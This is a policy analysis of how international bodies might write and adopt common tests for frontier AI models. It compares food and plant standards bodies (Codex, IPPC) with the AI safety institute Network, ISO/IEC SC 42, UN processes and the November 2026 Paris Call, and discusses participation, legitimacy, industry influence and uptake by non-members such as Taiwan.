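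Several proposals for AI treaties base oversight on something measurable, as uranium is for nuclear inspectors. This is usually computing power, because training a large model takes many specialised chips, which come from few suppliers. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the proposed thresholds for oversight range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations used in training, a ten-thousand-fold difference. The thresholds would need regular revision as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. One proposal would have states meet at least once a year to revise them, while two other researchers suggest a review every couple of months.

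An inspectorate that counted calculations would still need tests to find out what a model could do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty under which a network of government institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development. The treaty would give the institutes the legal force they now lack. But the paper cites the British institute's statement that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Decisions to pause development would therefore have to be based on more than test scores, and the treaty would need to specify who makes the decision when the evidence is unclear.

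Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, is sceptical about voluntary bodies. He argues that the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which writes banking standards, succeeded because countries or banks that ignored them suffered real penalties. Neither body can make its standards legally binding by itself. A voluntary standard like those of Codex might therefore still succeed if someone else penalised those who ignored it.

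### What a body like Codex would add

SC 42 has a wide membership, a formal procedure and a liaison with the WTO, and its standards arguably count as international under the TBT Agreement. Countries that wanted a common test could ask the Network to draft it and SC 42 to adopt it. This would cost less than founding a new organisation, and SC 42 has taken a small step in that direction by using the institutes' methods in 42119-8.

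In a body modelled on Codex or the IPPC, governments would decide on the standards. A health or security ministry could speak for its country directly, instead of working through a national standards body that also represents industry. This might make governments more willing to use the standards in law. It would also bring more diplomacy into technical questions, as the dispute over ractopamine did in Codex.

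It would also separate the experts who assess a model from the people who negotiate the standard. SC 42 has no equivalent of JECFA. An AI company's employee can help draft a testing standard there, and their knowledge is useful, but the company's models may later be tested against that standard. A scientific committee could question company experts without letting them decide. Its independence would depend on funding, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for developers, for organisations that developers pay, or for a few government institutes. A committee that paid ordinary public salaries might struggle to recruit them.

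Codex publishes its procedure, drafts and objections, so a government that loses an argument can at least see why. The Network publishes its conclusions but much less of the debate behind them. An AI body could publish its discussion of methods as Codex does, though it would have to keep dangerous tasks secret. A treaty that named the body would settle its status in trade law.

None of this would give the body access to models. Codex experts can get meat from a farm or a shop, but an AI developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model. The body would need contracts with developers or laws in the countries where they work. It would probably send its tests to national institutes that already had access, and so depend on the American and British ones.

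The last row of the table shows what a Codex-style body could have if governments funded it and gave it the necessary powers.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Openness | Access to models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | About 9 to 36 months for a full standard, sometimes longer | National experts, including company staff | National standards bodies from many countries | None of its own | Voluntary, but laws and contracts can refer to it |
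| The Network | About 7 months from meeting to guide | Government institutes, some of which test frontier models | Ten members | Through individual institutes' agreements with developers | None |
| UN processes | Probably years for a treaty | A panel that reviews research | All UN members | None | None yet; a convention would bind the states that joined |
| Planned industry authority | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Probably company engineers and outside advisers | Undecided | Probably the best, for its own members' models | None yet |
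| Codex-style body | Years for general rules; months for tasks, if delegated | Independent committees, if it could recruit them | All states | Through national institutes or new laws | A treaty or trade law could make its texts reference standards |

### Whether an open body could keep up

The second premise was that an open intergovernmental body can write a test and update it in time. No organisation in the table has yet done this for a frontier model. SC 42 is open but not strictly intergovernmental, and more than a year after its members voted on 42119-8, it had only a draft without numbers. The Network is intergovernmental and faster, but it is small, and its first guide helps people choose and run existing tests.

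A body that combined the two might work. Suppose governments spent three years agreeing on a general procedure, then let institutes write new tasks under it. If the institutes took four months and governments had 45 days to object, as they do with the IPPC's diagnostic protocols, each new set would take about five and a half months. A test that stayed useful for 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, would have more than eight useful months left, compared with five under ISO's shortest path.

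Secret tasks would make the objection period awkward, because a government cannot give technical reasons against a task it has not seen. Showing a test of weapons knowledge to every member would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. To let governments object without seeing the tasks, the institutes could circulate a description of them, the results of a few older open models on the old and new sets, and a report from reviewers chosen by several groups of countries. Some governments would still suspect that the tasks favoured another country's developers, and the body would have trouble proving otherwise.

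A testing body could also lose access to a model within days if the developer's home government cuts it off, as the US government's action against Anthropic in June showed. The body would need a written promise from the few countries with frontier developers that such orders would not stop its work, and those countries might be reluctant to give one.

Many countries could therefore plausibly write a general testing procedure together and revise it every few years. Writing the test tasks together would depend on delegation, secrecy rules and access that no open body has yet obtained. Governments could try the arrangement on tests for fraud or leaks of personal data before relying on it for weapons, since most of the tasks in those areas could be public and the institutes have already tested together there.

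## Participation, absence and legitimacy

A standards body can be open to every state and still lack the ones whose models most need testing. Governments are missing from international bodies for at least five reasons. Some cannot get in, some decline to join, and some withdraw. Others belong but lack the money or experts to take part, or take part but cannot get access to what they are supposed to check. These problems call for different remedies. A poor country may need travel grants or a testing laboratory, while a government that objects to the whole project may need concessions before it will join.

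### States that are shut out or stay out

Taiwan is the clearest case of exclusion. Codex admits members of the FAO or the WHO, and Taiwan belongs to neither, because China claims the island and holds the seat in the UN system. Taiwan therefore had no vote on ractopamine residues in 2012, although it was one of the markets that allowed none.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance also leaves out Taiwan, which is not a UN member state. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dialogue's July session as the first AI forum at which all 193 member states sat together with companies and researchers. Even in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement.

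China's absence from the Network is harder to classify as exclusion or refusal. Most of the Network's members are American allies or partners, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggested in 2024 that China might be reluctant to join such a forum. Exclusion and refusal can also reinforce each other, because the founders have little reason to invite a rival they expect to refuse, and China has little reason to ask to join.

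Some states that could join choose not to. China took up its place in the FAO in 1973 but joined the IPPC only in 2005, four years after it entered the WTO. By then, trade law had made plant health standards more important to its exporters, which may help to explain the timing.

In AI, the United States has declined to take part more than once. In February 2025, it and Britain refused to sign a Paris summit statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The 58 signatories included China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government cited national security and "global governance", while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

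The American position had not softened by September 2026. When British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a single set of global principles and standards, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The United States does cooperate in groups it leads. On 15 November 2026 it signed a Pax Silica declaration with nine other countries, including India, Japan and Britain. The declaration is mainly about protecting supply chains, but IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists AI security and resilience among five proposed areas of work. An American government might accept common tests more readily from a group like this than from a UN body, though China would then have a strong reason to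 stay out.

### Leaving the WHO and staying in Codex

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country kept its place in Codex because it remained in the FAO. Its delegates were still objecting to the vanilla standard at the Commission's session in July 2026.

The withdrawal may also have hurt Codex financially, because the United States had been the WHO's largest government donor and the WHO helps pay for Codex and its expert committees. A country can keep its vote in a standards body while taking away some of the money for the science behind the standards.

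The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 2026. The recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021 contains no tests for frontier models, so the departure matters little for evaluation. But UNESCO has no second parent organisation through which an American delegation could keep its seat. The founders of an AI standards body could let states join through more than one organisation, so that a state that fell out with one could stay on the technical committee through another.

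### Members who cannot afford to take part

About 119 of the 188 Codex member countries attended the July 2026 session, where governments adopted the year's standards. Some of the roughly 70 absent members may have had no interest in standards for products such as vanilla or curry leaves. For others the obstacle is probably cost, since Codex has many committees, each meeting in a different host country, and a small food ministry may have only one or two people to follow them all.

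The Codex limits on ractopamine passed by two votes. Members cast 143 ballots when Codex had more than 180 members, so the governments that did not vote could easily have changed the result.

The FAO and WHO set up the Codex Trust Fund to reduce this problem. From 2004 it mainly paid for delegates from developing countries to travel to meetings. A delegate without instructions can't contribute much, however. A second fund, which began in 2016, gives countries multi-year grants to build the national committees that study drafts and prepare positions. Richer governments voluntarily supply most of the money, so poorer members' participation depends partly on the goodwill of countries they may want to argue with.

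Kenya is in a similar position in AI. It belongs to the Network, but Adan and colleagues found no documented Kenyan runs in the joint exercises. Canada had none either, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Still, resources are very unequal. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

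An AI trust fund would cost more than the food one. Running ARC-AGI-3 once on GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $19,000 to $26,000, depending on the harness, which is enough to fly several delegates to Geneva. The fund would also have to pay engineers to run the tests and native speakers to grade the answers.

Many governments want this kind of help more than they want safety rules. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A standards body that offered poorer countries a test document but no means of using it would probably struggle to keep their attention.

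### Britain's access to American models

A country can have money, experts and a leading role in a standards body and still be unable to test anything. Food regulators face a mild version of this problem. The experts who assess pesticides for Codex rely heavily on unpublished studies owned by the manufacturers. Governments can read the experts' summaries but may not get the data they would need to repeat the assessment.

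Britain coordinates the Network, and its AI Security Institute has relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. Those agreements proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

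Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives the American explanation that officials wanted to secure their own country's systems before partners received the models. An official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had nevertheless tested Astra before its release.

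The request was formally for a delay, not a ban. But a pre-release test has to happen in the short time between a model's completion and its launch, so a delay of a few weeks can have the same effect as a refusal.

The administration then changed course. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, a Reuters report published by CNA on 11 October, cites the Telegraph's account that American developers could again give Britain early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, separately confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He is confident about access in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but warns that a country relying on someone else's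 technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan has also said that only Britain and the United States get frontier models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He has an interest in making British access sound special. But if he is roughly right, most of the Network's members can help write a test but cannot run it on a new model until its public release.

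Britain could pass a law requiring tests before deployment, and Narayan has said the government would consider it. Such a law would give the institute a right to test models that companies want to sell in Britain. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the closest that heads of government have come to endorsing common tests for frontier models.

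The first commitment in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. "Common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies" would support the framework and keep pace with the models. The declaration gives priority to the risks of dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to those from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. It recognises the Network's role in making methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions.

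The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. If they follow through, the shared format would address one of the field's most obvious problems, the 31 reporting formats that *Every Eval Ever* counted.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with credible outside evaluation. Governments recognise the need for clear liability when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger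 of people removing models' safeguards, but want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

Under the third commitment, companies and governments would share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger, and governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they have not agreed to create one.

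Under the Paris Call, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without changing who tests its models. Each national authority can establish or recognise its own safety standard, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of common standards. The text doesn't say who will write the common standards or by when. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that there are also no sanctions, and that no international authority could order a developer to suspend a model. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Call for lacking teeth.

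A declaration without deadlines or penalties can still be useful as a mandate, because officials who want money for joint testing can now point to a text their head of government signed. The declaration also names the Network, which is more specific than most summit language and directs the work to people who have already tested models together.

### Who signed

Accounts of the signatories differ. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's text lists nine states, the same six plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone,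 but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

The three additional states may have signed after the first list went out. *KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, names eight countries whose leaders joined France at the meeting, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list, so the Dutch list may instead have been copied from the list of participants. Nine is still the better-supported figure, because the Dutch text states that all nine signed on 9 November and the Netherlands is itself a signatory, but only the first six states appear on both lists.

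The Call is open to further signatures. Diario Huarpe's account of 18 November names no new ones.

The United States and China are on neither list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so the Trump administration evidently wanted to hear the discussion without accepting the commitments. Google, Meta and all Chinese companies are also absent. So are India and the EU, although the EU has the most developed law on frontier models and three of its member states signed. dpa-AFX reported that no official EU representative was among the participants and asked whether France was bypassing Brussels.

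OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, although the US government did not. The Call therefore includes companies that hold frontier models, which a treaty between the same states would not. But only weeks earlier the US government had asked two of these companies to keep models from British testers, and the Call gives them no protection if the government asks again.

The Call has far fewer signatories than the Paris statement of February 2025 and covers testing in much more detail. If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed the Call after refusing to sign the broader Paris statement.

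### Who belongs to what

The table includes some bodies that don't write tests, because governments might use these bodies to agree on a test. The Hiroshima Process Friends Group consists of governments that support the G7's voluntary guidance for AI developers. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025) lists its members. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy is open to countries outside Europe. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese project that 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026.

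| Body or text | United States | China | EU | India | African states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| IPPC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| SC 42 | Yes | Yes | No seat of its own, but the Commission has liaison status | Yes | Some, including Egypt and Rwanda in 2024 |
| The Network | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kenya |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Takes part, but is not a UN member state | Yes | All |
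| Paris Call | No | No | No | No | Sierra Leone, on the Dutch list |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Some, including Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Council of Europe treaty | Signed | No | Signed | No | None among the negotiators |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Yes | No | Unconfirmed | Few |

The United States and China both belong to the food and plant bodies, to SC 42 and to the UN. SC 42 works on AI but is slow. The UN's AI dialogue writes no standards, and the General Assembly has scheduled only one more session, in May 2027. The groups that focus on testing frontier models leave out China, India and nearly all of Africa.

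China is also working towards common tests through its own initiative. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If both this initiative and the Network grow, a country could choose between two sets of tests for reasons that have little to do with their quality.

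### Three sources of legitimacy

A standard is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it even when they would have preferred another. Those reasons can come from who was heard (which political scientists call input legitimacy), how fair the procedure was (throughput legitimacy), and whether the standard works (output legitimacy).

Wide membership may not keep participants in a standards body if they distrust its procedures. Nearly every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and so can be heard there. But *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports complaints that the ITU's procedures are not rigorous enough and let through poor or politically motivated proposals. It also reports that several important participants, including large American companies, dropped out.

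The ractopamine vote had a different weakness. Every Codex member could speak, the decision followed the rules, and the limits gave exporters a benchmark. But the losing side thought that the committee seeking a compromise had been neither transparent nor neutral, and that the experts had not resolved the scientific doubts. Because these objections concerned earlier stages of the process, a fair voting rule could not resolve them.

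The third source probably matters more for a test of a frontier model than for a limit on risk. Governments can check a method by running it, and if three institutes get the same score, a fourth has some reason to trust the method, whoever wrote it. No experiment can show that a 35% limit is correct, so the people who have to live with such a limit can reasonably want a say in it.

The sources also affect each other. A test that English speakers wrote and translated may work badly in Telugu, as the joint exercises suggested, so hearing from more countries can make a test better as well as fairer.

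### Whether a small group is faster and less accepted

A few expert governments would probably write standards faster than the whole world could, but those standards would be less widely accepted. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues this by comparing three possible groups. The first consists of the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The second is built around the United States and China. The third includes all interested states, through SC 42, which had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024.

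| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All interested states | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) |

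These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements, and they date from before the Network started work. All ten of the Network's members except Kenya were Seoul signatories, so the Network's record is a fair test of the first row.

The record mostly supports the claim about speed. The Network finished its guide in about seven months, while SC 42 has only a draft of 42119-8 after more than a year, though the Network had the easier task. But a small group can also stall. No one has found a joint exercise published since July 2025, and the United States, the member with the most frontier developers, did not take part in the last one, which matters a great deal in a group of ten.

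The evidence on acceptance is mixed. The paper predicted that China might resist the small group's standards and that the established standards organisations might resent the competition. The second prediction has not come true so far, and the proposal for 42119-8 cites the Network's exercises as examples to build on. China's separate initiative on evaluation fits the first prediction, but a country can start its own programme without rejecting anyone else's tests.

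The medium rating for an American–Chinese group seems odd at first, because two governments negotiating behind closed doors would hear from fewer people than the Seoul signatories, and the paper concedes that most of the world would be left out. It argues that other countries would probably adopt standards backed by the two largest AI powers. That is a prediction about influence, and a small country might follow such a standard because it had no choice and still consider it unfair. A single "medium" rating hides the fact that the group would do badly on who is heard and possibly very well on results.

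Such a group might not be quick, either. According to the paper, American suspicion of China is likely to be the main barrier. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents.

The plant health system handles the trade-off better than any of the three groups. Governments let a small committee approve the IPPC's diagnostic protocols because they all belong to the body that gave it the job and can object to the result. A small group can therefore write the standards if a much larger group chose it and can overrule it. The Network has no such mandate from the states outside it. Some acceptance could still come later, since the paper suggests that the small group submit its standards to SC 42.

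The paper gives both safety thresholds and test methods to the small group, on the grounds that like-minded countries agree more easily because they share values and an attitude to risk. This is sensible for thresholds that apply only to the countries that wrote them. But countries with different attitudes to risk could share test methods, as their food laboratories do, and keeping the methods inside a like-minded group would give up the chance of a common measure with China in order to reach agreement faster.

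### Industry influence in food and AI

Critics have long accused Codex of listening too much to companies. Industry associations attend as observers, and governments can put company employees in their national delegations. British campaigners counted the people at Codex meetings around 1990 and found that about a quarter represented industry and only about 1% represented public-interest groups. That count is old, but food companies can still justify paying someone to follow a committee for five years, which few consumer groups can do.

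Companies also supply much of the evidence. A manufacturer that wants a limit for its pesticide pays for the studies that the experts read. The experts can ask for more, but they rarely have the money to run their own trials, and outsiders often can't see the original studies.

Defenders of Codex reply that observers have no vote, that independent scientists assess the evidence, and that nobody else would pay for the studies. The ractopamine limits partly support their argument, because they are stricter than what American producers were already allowed, but they still gave the producers the international limit above zero that they most needed.

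Food companies also have competing interests. Exporters and importers, or organic farmers and drug manufacturers, may give their governments opposing advice. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and they may all want the same thing on questions such as how much access to give testers.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* warns of a particular risk in SC 42, whose members are general standards organisations that mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and so turn to experts at home, many of whom work for AI companies. It proposes that government testing institutes become the main advisers to their national standards organisations. This could work in Britain or Japan, but most countries have no such institute.

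Cost is another difficulty, because ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall, whereas Codex standards are free to read. The price might matter to a university or a small ministry, though not to a large developer, and it is harder to criticise a text that one has to buy.

Companies have recently gained a more visible place among governments. AI executives joined the leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, and a commission that the ITU helped launch in July includes both heads of state and people from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Companies also signed the Paris Call alongside states. Industry money also supports much of the research on these arrangements. The Brookings Institution, which published the analysis by Tanner and colleagues, discloses that its donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

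The case for including companies is stronger in AI than in food. AI companies own the models, employ most of the people who know how to test them, and can tell a committee when a proposed test is easy to cheat. Diario Huarpe reports that companies argue too much openness would expose weaknesses or sensitive data, which is true of some tests. Researchers reply that they need deep access to audit a model properly. If only the companies on a committee knew whether a test posed a security risk, the other members would have no way to judge whether the companies were objecting for security reasons or to protect their own interests.

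Participants in the Brookings discussion generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the government institutes. A scientific committee on the Codex model would also need to publish who employs each adviser and what each company has asked for. It might still struggle to find enough experts who do not expect to work for a developer afterwards.

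## Uptake by states outside the body

Membership of a standards body does not determine whether a state uses its standards. Members of Codex can ignore its texts, and a government can copy one into its law without joining. Adoption by non-members matters a great deal for AI testing, because the United States, China and India are each missing from at least one of the groups now working towards common tests.

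### What the food and plant bodies know about use

Codex and the IPPC have limited information about how their standards are used. In 2025 they published a joint report on the subject with the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). Codex first surveyed its members on their use of its texts in 2022, and 52% replied. In 2023, 69% replied, but almost 60 of the 189 members did not.

A gap of that size makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose 80% of the members that replied said they used a particular text. The share of all members using it could then be anywhere from 55% to 86%, depending on how many of those that did not reply also use it. The lower half of that range seems more likely, since a ministry that lacks the staff to answer a survey may also lack the staff to apply the text.

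The answers also have weaknesses, because governments report on themselves and read the same question in different ways. WOAH accepts that it cannot rule out biased responses, so it also compiles yearly indicators from other records, such as countries' notices to the WTO. The IPPC's general surveys in 2012 and 2016 found that countries failed to apply standards because they lacked staff or money, and sometimes because the text was badly worded. Temporary grants pay for most of this monitoring, and Codex's share depends on a project that South Korea funds.

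Showing what a standard achieves is harder still. The joint report's example is a Codex code for reducing mould toxins in cereals. After Brazil applied it, toxin levels in maize fell and maize exports roughly quadrupled. But exports also depend on harvests, prices and exchange rates, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the code. The surveys go to members, so they don't measure use by non-members.

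An AI body would find uptake easier to track because there are few frontier developers and most publish a report with each major model. It could count how many reports cite its test, then ask for transcripts from a sample. It would need to record separately whether a law or contract names the test, whether anyone ran the test as written, and whether a result changed a decision. A country could name the test in its laws or contracts without having a laboratory able to run it.

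### What the plant treaty asks of outsiders

Under Article XVIII of the IPPC's *International Plant Protection Convention* (2024), the parties "shall encourage" states that have not joined to do so and to apply plant health measures consistent with the treaty and its standards. The treaty uses softer wording for the parties' own conduct in Article X, under which they "should take into account, as appropriate," the same standards.

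Members have a firmer duty to encourage outsiders to use the standards than to use the standards themselves. This is understandable, because an insect that arrives from a non-member does just as much damage as one from a member, and encouragement takes governments almost no effort. The treaty attaches no penalty or reward to this encouragement, and it promises technical assistance only to members.

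A state outside the treaty also lacks some useful rights. A party that adopts a new import rule must send it to other parties that the rule may directly affect, and must explain its reasons if one of them asks. In a dispute, a party can ask the head of FAO to appoint a committee of experts. An outsider that belongs to the WTO does get similar notice and explanations under the SPS Agreement.

An AI treaty could easily include a similar article, but it would probably have as little effect on its own. The article would do more if laboratories in non-member states could join trial runs of a new test. They would learn the method and could report faults in it, even without a vote.

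### Taiwan's rules on wooden pallets

Taiwan is outside both Codex and the IPPC but has belonged to the WTO since 2002, which makes it a good test of whether an outsider will use the standards. It does use ISPM 15, the standard for wooden packaging. The shipping company K Line told customers in its *Customer Advisories and Announcements* that from January 2009 Taiwan would require such packaging to be heat-treated or fumigated in line with ISPM 15 and to carry the standard's mark.

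Exporting governments give their traders much the same instructions. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (2011) adds that importers must treat, destroy or send back packaging that does not comply. The Australian Department of Agriculture tells exporters that packaging for Taiwan must be made of debarked wood, in accordance with the standard.

USDA's *FAIRS Country Report Annual* (2026), an American guide to Taiwan's import rules, describes the wood packaging rules more cautiously, as "loosely based" on ISPM 15. Both descriptions can be right, since Taiwan may use the standard's treatments and mark but vary other details. The New Zealand guidance does mention an exemption that is not in the standard.

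It is less clear whether Taiwan's own pallet makers may use the mark. According to EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, FAO has made it available to parties to the IPPC and to FAO members, and Taiwan is neither. The North American plant protection organisation's *2014 Workshop on Implementation of ISPM 15* (NAPPO, 2014) lists Taiwan among the places where FAO had asked to register the symbol as a trademark. IPPC (2017) set out plans to register it in seven places outside the treaty if money was available. Registration helps FAO act against counterfeit marks, but does not itself give anyone permission to use the symbol.

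A body that issued certificates for AI models would also have to decide whether institutes in states outside it could issue them. If it refused, developers in those states would have to send their models abroad for testing, which they or their governments might not accept. If it agreed, it would need some way to supervise institutes whose governments had accepted no obligations.

### Taiwan's limits on pesticides

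Taiwan follows Codex less closely. USDA reports that it does not automatically adopt Codex residue limits, and that some of its own limits are lower. Where it has set no limit for a pesticide, it in effect allows no residue. *Experience Sharing on Current Practice in Establishing Import Tolerances for Pesticide Residues* (Liao 2022), a presentation by a Taiwanese food official at the WTO, lists Codex as one of several references, alongside the limits of the United States, the EU, Japan and Australia. Taiwan then makes its own risk assessment based on what people there eat.

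Taiwan starts by multiplying the acceptable daily intake by an average body weight of 60 kilograms. Food must account for less than 80% of the result, with the rest left for water and other sources such as air. If the estimated intake from food is between 70% and 80%, officials also check groups such as infants. At 80% or more, they lower the proposed limit or reject it.

Suppose the acceptable daily intake of a pesticide is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 60-kilogram person could take in 0.6 milligrams a day, of which less than 0.48 could come from food. If Codex allows 1 milligram per kilogram of rice, someone who eats 300 grams of rice a day takes in at most 0.3 milligrams from it, and someone who eats 500 grams takes in at most 0.5. Using the same science, a country where people eat 300 grams a day could accept the Codex limit, but one where they eat 500 grams could not.

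Setting residue limits independently is slow. *Taiwan MRL Policy Update* (Chen and Kuss, 2022) reports that an application for a new limit takes at least 18 months and usually two years or longer. In 2021, 253 applications were waiting for review, and reviewers completed 67. At that rate, the queue would take almost four years to clear even with no new applications. Much of the burden falls on foreign growers, because their shipments can be rejected for residues that Codex permits.

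Taiwan accepts safety studies from laboratories in OECD countries and in other countries that take part in the OECD's system for mutual acceptance of data, as well as studies from countries that have their own agreement with Taiwan. It does not insist on repeating the laboratory work. Taiwan relies on test results from a system run largely by the OECD, although it is not a member.

Taiwan therefore adopts others' methods and data more readily than their limits, which is consistent with the argument that an AI body should start with test methods. Taiwan is only one example, though, and its heavy dependence on trade gives it unusually strong reasons to accept foreign tests, which the United States and China are freer to refuse.

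### How a standard reaches an outsider

Import conditions are the most direct way for a state outside the body to apply its standards. Anyone shipping goods on wooden pallets to Taiwan has to meet ISPM 15, regardless of which bodies their own government has joined. A state could similarly require a report from a shared AI test before a developer sold its banks or hospitals access to a model. It would not have to repeat every test. Taiwan's food inspectors normally sample 2% to 10% of batches, raise this to between 20% and 50% after one violation, and may check every batch after two. An AI regulator could rerun a small part of each test and check more of the work of developers whose earlier reports had proved unreliable.

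A government can also copy the standard into its own law. This needs no permission, but the copy can go out of date. If the law names version 3 of a test and the body replaces it with version 4, developers must keep running the old one. The law could refer to "the current version" instead, but then the body could change the country's rules without the country having a vote. A sensible compromise would let the national regulator approve each new version by a short order.

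A country sometimes adopts others' ideas about risk before it adopts their tests. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports. Shared categories would help Chinese and foreign officials agree on which dangers to test for, though they don't make test results comparable.

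The third route is through companies. A capability test costs the same whether the developer sells the model in one country or fifty, so a developer that runs it for one market may as well give every customer the result. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European rules through companies' worldwide practices. The effect is strongest when a company can't cheaply make a separate product for the strict market. By this reasoning, capability tests should spread more easily than rules on safeguards, because a developer can switch on extra filters only for users in one country.

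Finally, a state can recognise another state's tests. It might accept a foreign laboratory's results from the same test, as Taiwan does with pesticide studies. Or it might accept a different test as giving the same protection, which trade lawyers call equivalence. The SPS Agreement requires an importing country to accept a different health measure if the exporting country objectively shows that it achieves the importer's level of protection.

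Equivalence could let China and the Network's members keep their own tests and still use each other's results. They would first have to run both tests on the same models. Even if the tests gave the same result for 18 out of 20 models, the country with the stricter test would be right to refuse recognition if the other two models were dangerous and only its test had caught them. The trial would need plenty of models close to the limit, since almost any two tests will give the same result for a very weak model.

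### Certifying countries through trade

All these routes leave a state outside the body free to do nothing. The International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 would put pressure on such states by certifying countries. Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting important inputs to them, especially advanced chips.

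The proposal also suggests making both restrictions a condition of certification. A country that joined to protect its own trade would then have to restrict trade with those still outside, so each new member would increase the pressure on the rest. Chips suit this purpose because officials can count them and suppliers can withhold them. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the threshold for oversight would be 10²⁴ calculations in training, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Countries would have to oversee considerably more models than the EU does.

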